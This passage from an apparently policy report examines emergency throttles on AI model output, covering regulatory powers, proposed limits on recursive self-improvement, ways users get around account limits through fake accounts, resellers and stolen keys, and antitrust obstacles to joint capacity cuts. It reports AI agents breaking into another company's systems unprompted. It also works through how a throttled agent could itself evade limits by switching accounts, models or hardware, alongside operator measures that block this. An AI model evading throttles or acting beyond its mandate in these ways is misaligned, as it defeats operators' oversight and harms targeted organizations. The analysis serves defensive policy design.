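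The EU's AI Act comes closer to what an emergency throttle needs. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to take measures against a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A limit on tokens could reasonably count as such a measure, although the article doesn't mention one. Because the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, this power is better suited to dangers that develop over weeks than over minutes.

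China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency, if the State Council approves. The authorities could use this power to slow or cut access to a model in one region, but it applies to networks, so it would not directly limit agents working inside a data center. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let regulators order a provider that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service.

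A law written for this purpose could state the limit in terms that a provider's software can apply. For example, an order might cap the combined output of a model and all versions made from the same weights at 40 percent of the recent average for that hour of the day. The cap would last 72 hours and exempt registered essential users. The provider wouldn't have to guess what counts as compliance or know anyone's nationality.

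### The speed limits proposed in November 2026

Five months after the suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to give the government more power over AI companies. In September, he had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

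#### What the speed limit restricts

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

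This is a limit on running a finished model, but for one purpose only. During the wait, the company could still run as many copies as it liked for its customers, at full speed. The effect on development depends on how long each generation takes to build:

time per generation = development time + waiting period

Suppose that AI has reduced development time to 30 days and that each generation needs the previous one's help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each generation take 90 to 120 days. Even if development time fell to almost nothing, the wait would limit a company to four to six generations a year. The real delay could be shorter, because an older model can keep working on the next generation during the wait.

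Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On the same assumptions, 14 days would allow up to 26 generations a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the commitment hopelessly weak. He supposes that AI might reach a dangerous level of capability six generations after self-improvement starts. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while six waits of the proposed legal length would add 12 to 18 months.

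Neither version would do much about a cascade that has already started. During the waiting period, a company could probably even run hacking tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, as safety work.

#### Training, running or both

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under Amodei's other principles, authorities could stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, provided they followed clear procedures. Authorities could also block models whose safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei prefers this to capping the computing power that companies use to improve their models, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

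In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, say they want limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligent AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

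| Proposal | Effect on training | Effect on running models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | Delays the new model's help with its successor | Bars one use of a new model for 60–90 days | Law, with extensions by an agency |
| Amodei: testing and audits | Authorities can stop it | Authorities can stop release or internal use | Government, with licensed testers |
| Amodei: capability thresholds | Authorities can block it | Authorities can block deployment | A qualified agency |
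| Altman and Brockman: capability limits | Restricts how capable a model may become | No limit on speed or copies | Standards shared among companies |

Amodei's proposals, as these accounts describe them, would let the government permit or forbid a particular model or use. They don't include an order to serve fewer tokens or run fewer copies, although a law that lets an agency stop internal use could easily let it order a partial reduction too.

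More basically, the measure OpenAI suggests for comparing models doesn't account for how many copies are running. That measure, perplexity, is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and it is the same whether a company runs one copy or a thousand. Yet METR concluded that the agents in July achieved things together that a single agent probably could not have. A capability limit therefore needs a separate limit on how much of a model can run in an emergency. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

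The two companies also disagree about enforcement. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and wants binding law. Diario TI found that Altman and Brockman did not give governments a specific role, say who would check compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking the limits. Agreements among competitors raise antitrust problems, which a later section covers.

### Opposition to the powers

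Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the weak point in Amodei's plan. In comments that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei's essay discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would hold a "kill switch". He also argues that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

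Russia's record gives some support to the concern about officials, because Roskomnadzor used its power to get political posts deleted. The June suspension raises a milder version of the same concern, since the government could disable a widely used product without publicly explaining the danger. A throttling order would do less harm than a ban, so officials might issue one more readily. They could also slow one company to help its competitor.

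David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answers that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public. The charge is weaker against an emergency throttle than against a licensing scheme, because a temporary cut would hurt the largest providers most.

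Other critics think companies could evade such powers too easily. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports stronger law but doubts that required tests and risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, because the company is the only source for both the original and new dates.

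A throttle would be somewhat easier to check. Customers can measure how fast a model answers them, though an auditor would need access to the provider's meters to confirm that total output had fallen. To limit abuse by officials, the law could require the agency to publish each order within a day and get a court's approval to extend it beyond 72 hours. The published version could omit technical details that would help an attacker, as long as it identified the model, the size of the cut and the end date. Customers could then tell a government throttle from an overloaded server, and the company would have a specific order to challenge.

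## Getting around usage limits

A provider will probably apply much of a throttle through limits on individual accounts, whether the order comes from a government or the provider itself. Those limits don't stop someone who can open more accounts, use another customer's account or switch to another model. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to copy Claude, and its reports on them are the best evidence of how little account limits can restrict a determined user.

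### How many small accounts equal a large one

Under the standard limits that Anthropic published in November 2026, five accounts on the Start tier can together generate as many tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5 as one account on Scale, the top tier. With Fable 5.2, matching a Scale account takes eight Start accounts.

Spending caps are a stronger constraint. A Start account can spend $500 a month and a Scale account $200,000, so it takes 400 Start accounts to match one Scale account's monthly spending. In a short emergency, though, five Start accounts could produce as much as the Scale customer until they had spent their combined $2,500.

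Some new customers start on the Evaluation tier, whose lower limits are partly meant to prevent fraud. If those limits were a tenth of the Start tier's, it would take 50 Evaluation accounts to match the limits of one Scale account on Opus 5.5. Somebody who opened the accounts months earlier and used them a little would avoid these lower limits.

### False accounts, resellers and stolen keys

The simplest way around a usage limit is to open many accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial resellers that do this and sell access to people in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that resell Claude, and replace each banned account with a new one.

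Pooling also hides who is using the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The company also says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. A throttle on one suspicious account could therefore slow service for people who don't know their requests go through it.

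A program uses a key to reach a customer's account, and anyone who steals the key gets that customer's limits. In one case from the same report, criminals stole AI keys while breaking into companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A large company's key would give a thief a high limit immediately, and a hospital's key might also give the thief priority during a throttle.

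Users can also divide work among AI companies. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

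The September report gives much larger totals. The last column divides the use that Anthropic linked to a group of accounts by the number of accounts and days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts in the part Anthropic describes | Exchanges per account per day in that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | More than 3,500 at the peak | About 860 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July | 5,380 | About 6 |
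| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | – |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company.

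These accounts stayed far below their limits. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average account made about 0.6 requests a minute. In November, the Start tier's limit for the Claude models involved was 1,000 requests a minute. If that limit also applied during the campaign, Anthropic could have cut it by 99 percent, to 10 a minute, and still allowed the average account about 17 times the requests it was making. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, so a cut that deep would have affected them.

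An average of 860 requests a day is also close to what a busy developer might make. It equals about ten coding sessions of the average length that Zhu and colleagues recorded. To halve the campaign's requests with account limits alone, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about five such sessions a day, and Alibaba could have responded by using twice as many accounts.

Banning accounts did not immediately stop the campaign either. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly shifted to the second. An operator with a spare pool could respond to an emergency throttle the same way.

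#### How reliable the counts are

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Its counts for Alibaba have also changed a lot. In June, it alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September total is consistent with that figure only if Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July, or if Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. An average that high is possible, given the reported peak.

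US security agencies support the general accusation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarizes a joint report by the NSA, FBI and CISA that accuses six companies of copying American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun.

China's commerce ministry said in July that the American accusations lacked a factual and legal basis and that American companies also distill Chinese models, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026). Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), a report on the June accusation for China's Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as calling the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time of that report.

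Even if Anthropic misidentified some of the companies, it probably didn't invent the thousands of accounts. The size of the resale market also suggests that accounts are easy to get.

### What a verified account costs

Identity checks are supposed to make extra accounts expensive, but brokers can pay people very little to pass them. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people whom brokers had recruited through social media. One woman earned about a dollar for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card the brokers supplied. A student who recruited about 20 others received a little over a dollar for each completed job. Neither knew who would use the accounts. Some brokers had earlier run the same business for cryptocurrency exchanges.

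On November 8, an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. Prices started at 65 yuan (about $10), and another shop charged $20. At $20 each, verifying 400 accounts would cost $8,000, or 4 percent of the $200,000 those accounts could spend in a month under the Start tier's cap. That shop advertised the check alongside ordinary subscriptions, so checks on business accounts might cost more.

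Purchased accounts don't always work. A researcher paid about $190 for one and was never able to log in, and one seller warned that Anthropic might ban a Claude account immediately after it passed the check. The founder of a small image-generation company told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He usually needed six or seven at a time and for a while bought replacements, but he has begun moving some work to Google's Gemini. Bans may therefore reduce this kind of use in the long run, but not within the hours that matter in an emergency.

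### Identity checks and links between accounts

Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail. MWS AI, a Russian AI company, estimates that about nine in ten active accounts in Russia faced some restriction, from an identity check to a full block, after Anthropic tightened its rules on supported regions in mid-November. It also estimates that fewer than 5 percent of the users asked to verify themselves succeeded. CNews reported both estimates in *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026).

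A grey market soon appeared in Russia too, with middlemen recruiting construction and factory workers from neighboring countries to pass the checks. The founder of another Russian AI company guesses that 30 to 40 percent of Claude's users there still get around the blocks, according to TASS's *Claude may contain digital fingerprints of users*. Both companies stand to gain if Russians stop using Claude, so none of these estimates is very reliable. Together they suggest that a country-wide check can remove a lot of casual use within weeks but still fail to stop the people who try hardest to get around it.

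Looking for connections between accounts is more promising, because it works even when every account is registered with a real person's identity documents. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. It tries to trace such accounts to one organization and act against them together, because the operator replaces accounts that are banned one by one. MWS AI guesses that Anthropic also records technical details of users' devices, because it blocks new accounts in Russia so quickly.

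KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. That is fast for fraud detection, but a cascade that doubled every ten minutes would grow about 4,000-fold in two hours.

Anthropic's best-known result concerns the copying of Claude's reasoning, not access to the model. In October, it announced that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of that reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026). Much of the drop comes from hiding the reasoning better. For example, new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick newer models into revealing it. OpenAI's similar measures cut the success rate of one kind of extraction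 from 54 percent to 0.2 percent in its own tests, unwire.hk reports. These measures make it harder to copy a model, but they would hardly affect an agent that only needs the model's ordinary answers.

When a limit applies to the whole model, an operator can't raise the total by opening extra accounts, but can get a larger share of it. If a provider divides 40 million output tokens a minute equally among 10,000 active accounts, each gets 4,000, and an operator with 500 fake accounts gets 2 million, as much as a Scale customer normally gets on Opus 5.5. The provider should therefore divide capacity according to past use and also give a single share to each group of accounts it suspects one operator controls.

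### Checks on customers who rent chips

Someone who runs a model on rented chips doesn't need an account with an AI company. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes some of these customers easier to identify. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another listed country. That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also covers linked data centers and access through intermediaries.

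The rule relies on know-your-customer checks, in which a seller finds out who is really buying. Chip suppliers must ask foreign data centers whether they check who owns their customers, and must keep records of the answers. If a data center refuses to provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

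The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. That history could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

As part of an emergency brake, the rule would mainly help officials find out who owns a large customer before anything goes wrong. It doesn't require data centers to record which models their customers run or to be able to slow those models down. It also applies only to customers whose companies are based in certain places, so it would not cover a dangerous group of agents belonging to a company in California or London.

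### What the checks cost honest users

Every measure that makes evasion harder also catches some legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation filters below 0.1 percent. If the rate were 0.1 percent for each request and the errors were independent, the filters would interrupt about 8 percent of coding sessions with 84 model calls. The real share is probably lower, because filters tend to make repeated errors on the same unusual work.

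Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, says he was one of those users. *Anthropic заблокировала работу главы Epic Games в Claude* (2026) reports his complaint that Claude blocked part of his work on set theory as suspected distillation, although he used a company account for only an hour or two a day. Anthropic had not commented, so his account is the only one. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, which makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers but means honest customers can be charged for blocked requests too.

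The new protections may also require developers to change software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Until then, developers can let the system drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens. During a throttle on output, the extra tokens would use up a customer's allowance sooner.

Strict checks would be hardest on people who need access suddenly. An investigator or a hospital that opened an account during an emergency would look much like a fraudster, because the account would have no history and a sharp rise in use. A provider that freezes new accounts would need another way to admit these users, such as the temporary approvals described earlier for essential users.

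### Open-weight models on private hardware

Account checks can't stop people from running a model whose weights they already have. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months, and expected it to grow to about nine if distillation became impossible. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so better protection against distillation might also make open-weight models less useful for getting around a throttle.

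If open-weight models lag the leading models by four months, that offers considerable protection when the danger comes from something only the newest model can do, but less when the ability has been around for a while. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so if the lag held for hacking skills, open-weight models would have reached the level of July's leading models by about November.

Restrictions on hosted models already push customers toward open-weight models. MWS AI says more than half of its business contacts plan to use open Chinese models more within three months and have begun preparing their own systems for them. Customers don't necessarily need their own chips, because several companies may host the same open-weight model. If one host slowed it, customers could switch to another.

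The amount of hardware outside the large providers is hard to estimate, but a dangerous group of agents may not need much. On the assumptions used earlier, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would have run about 480 streams at once. That would take 40 H100 chips at 100 streams per replica, or 768 chips at five streams per replica, which is more realistic for agents with long histories. Even 768 chips is only slightly above the threshold in the November rule.

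By the earlier estimate, the world had AI chips equal to about 15 million H100s in January 2026. A throttle that covered 99.9 percent of that capacity would leave the equivalent of 15,000 H100s, enough for about 20 such groups on the less favorable assumption. The uncovered chips could not replace the large providers for ordinary customers, so the throttle would still greatly reduce total AI use. But it wouldn't reliably stop a small group that had prepared to move to the uncovered chips.

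### Whether a throttled agent could do this itself

An agent could in principle use some of these routes without a person's help. The agent software usually keeps the session's history, so a session can continue on another account or another model. To switch, the agent would need a working credential, permission to change its own settings and a network connection to the other service.

Agents have already shown some of the necessary skills. In one criminal operation Anthropic describes, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. People directed that operation, so it isn't evidence that agents steal access on their own initiative. The Hugging Face incident is more worrying in this respect, because agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

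Opening new accounts would be harder for an agent, since it would need a way to pay and might have to pass a face check. The Indonesian market suggests it could hire someone to open them, though a human broker would be easier to find than an agent posing as one. Moving to an open-weight model would require suitable chips, which most ordinary computers an agent might break into don't have. Stolen or carelessly stored keys therefore look like the most practical route for an agent that must act within minutes.

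Operators can close much of this route before an emergency. They can keep credentials in a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees a key it could copy or replace. They can also block connections to every AI service except the one the agent is supposed to use. Any attempt to reach another service during a throttle would then fail and give the operator a good reason to suspend that session.

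## Antitrust law and joint capacity limits

A throttled user may be able to switch to a rival company that still sells a similar service at full speed, without needing false accounts or stolen keys. Suppose three AI providers each serve 100 units of work and one cuts its service to 40. If half of the 60 displaced units move to the other two, total use falls by only 10 percent. If all three cut their service by 20 percent, total use falls by 20 percent and customers can turn only to smaller companies and open-weight models. But US antitrust law usually prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, as a cartel does, whatever their reason.

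Each provider also has a reason to let the others throttle first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this idea to AI development, and it also applies to throttling. The table gives one provider's profit, in invented units, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival throttles | Rival doesn't throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Provider throttles | 80 | 40 |
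| Provider doesn't throttle | 100 | 60 |

The provider earns 20 more by staying at full speed, whatever its rival does. If both do so, the emergency gets worse and each earns 60 instead of 80. The dilemma is milder for a throttle than for a long pause in development, since fewer customers will change suppliers over three slow days. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes act alone.

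### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement, which can be an informal understanding, and that it unreasonably restrains trade. Companies that merely behave alike haven't broken Section 1, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Courts have two main ways of judging whether a restraint is unreasonable.

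Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se too, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). A joint throttle fits this category even better than a joint pause in research, because it directly reduces the number of tokens customers can buy.

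Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If it does, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way. A joint throttle would be hard to defend at this last step if each provider could have throttled separately after receiving the same warning.

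The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, so the risk remains even if the federal government chooses not to. Customers who win receive three times their losses.

### The safety defense in court

The Supreme Court has rejected public-interest defenses in three cases that bear on a joint throttle. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition generally produces better results, and that an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

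*Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) shows that a safety argument can fail even under the rule of reason. A group of dentists refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court declined to condemn the refusal per se but still found it illegal. It compared the dentists' argument to the engineers' argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), and added that the evidence didn't show that insurers' use of X-rays harmed patients.

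In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defense. AI companies could point out that they weren't throttling to get more money. The Court also distinguished the boycott from lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The lawyers were free to ask the city together for higher fees, and AI companies can likewise ask Congress together for a law that throttles them all.

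These cases leave room for the argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes this argument, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs.

Companies could test the claim about output with numbers. Cutting service to 40 percent for three days loses about 43 hours of normal output. If the danger is a complete outage lasting a week, or 168 hours, the throttle raises expected output only if it lowers the chance of that outage by at least 26 percentage points. Few providers could prove that during an emergency. The argument also fits poorly with dangers such as database theft, which doesn't reduce anyone's supply of tokens.

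Courts are more lenient toward agreements on safety standards, which can help buyers compare products and trust them. Felstead notes that a federal law guarantees that standards bodies will be judged under the rule of reason when they develop standards. The process still has to be fair. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit filled a meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. AI companies could probably adopt a standard that requires every provider to be able to throttle a model within five minutes and to test this ability twice a year. Each provider would still have to decide for itself when to use the throttle.

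### Joint capacity cuts in the EU

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition and other policies bans agreements that restrict competition, and names limits on production as an example. Unlike Section 1, it contains a written exception. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is legal if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
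2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable.
4. It doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if someone challenges them.

The leading case on joint capacity cuts is the *Irish Beef* judgment of 2008. Ireland had more beef-processing capacity than it needed, and the main processors planned to remove about a quarter of it. Companies that stayed in business would pay others to close their plants. They would also pay a levy on each animal, with a higher rate for animals above their usual share. The EU's Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by its purpose, even though it was meant to rescue an industry in crisis. The Irish courts could still consider the exception, but the processors dropped their claim in 2011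 before the courts gave a final ruling on it.

A throttle that lets each provider serve a fixed share of its recent traffic has the same defect as the levy, because it prevents a growing company from taking customers from the others. It has a better chance of qualifying for the exception than the beef plant closures, which would have been permanent, because it would last days. The companies would have to show that separate throttles couldn't have worked.

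In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making their least efficient models, partly because it would reduce pollution. But it fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about a billion dollars. The Commission's top antitrust official now thinks competition in AI reduces risk, according to the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

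### Four ways to coordinate a throttle

The legal risk of a throttle depends mainly on how much the providers promise one another.

| Design | Antitrust risk | What could create liability |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider acts alone under criteria it has published | Low | Signs of a hidden agreement |
| Providers share incident warnings | Low to moderate | Sharing business plans, or a common response |
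| Providers agree to throttle at the same time | High | The agreement itself |
| A law orders them to throttle | Very low | Anything they agree beyond the order |

#### Independent action under public criteria

Under the first design, a provider might announce that it will halve the output of its agents whenever two of its own danger signals appear. Other providers can read the announcement and adopt similar rules, since no law requires them to ignore what a competitor does in public.

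The provider should avoid making its own throttle depend on its competitors' throttles. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that with such conditions, the commitments, notifications and checks that make a joint pause more likely to work are also good evidence of an agreement.

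#### Shared incident warnings

A warning can describe the danger without mentioning anyone's capacity. For example, one provider could tell the others which systems a group of agents is attacking, which stolen keys it uses and how to recognize its requests. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls their statement a useful model for AI incidents but warns that it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on output or release dates.

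Automating warnings between AI providers could increase their antitrust risk. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that allegedly gave private data to the same pricing software and largely followed its advice, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case in Las Vegas. If AI providers sent confidential traffic figures to a shared service and all made the cuts it recommended, their customers could bring the same kind of claim. A safer service would send only the technical warning and let each provider choose its response.

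#### An agreed simultaneous throttle

The third design would work best among willing providers but has the worst legal prospects. A contract to cut output by 60 percent when an alarm sounds is an output limit on its face, even if the cut is temporary.

An independent auditor might reduce the antitrust risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version of coordinated pausing in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one company's model fails a test. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would give the companies a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failure would still reduce another's output, so a court could disregard the fact that the contracts are separate. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggests that the companies should have emphasized joint safety protocols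 and treated slower releases as a consequence. That would improve their case only if the protocols were the real purpose.

#### A throttle ordered by law

Companies that obey a binding order aren't conspiring, even if they all cut output at the same time. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Such a law could presumably let the judge order a partial cut as well.

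An informal request from an official would not give the same protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their plan to keep surplus gasoline off the market. The Supreme Court answered that even tacit approval would not have made the plan legal. If someone at the White House asks three AI companies to slow down during a cascade, each can decide to do so by itself, but they shouldn't then hold a call with each other to settle the size of the cut.

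### The September 2026 call for coordination

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on September 12, 2026, brought these questions into public debate. In the second of its three steps, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example in which a model that can break into software at a certain success rate has to pass agreed safety tests before its developer continues. The companies might also limit the computing used for training or the use of AI to improve AI. These measures mostly concern development, and none limits how much inference a provider may serve from a released model.

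Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver limited to conversations would let providers discuss a joint throttle but not agree to one. Less than a month later, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

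Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They say that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

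Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the subscribers may struggle to show what they lost. Customers could prove their losses from a joint throttle much more easily, because they would have records of every refused request.

#### Responses from officials and experts

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers against competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open, saying the government was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on cyberattacks to cover AI. He also offered to meet any leading AI company, but none had yet asked, according to Perfil's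 *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

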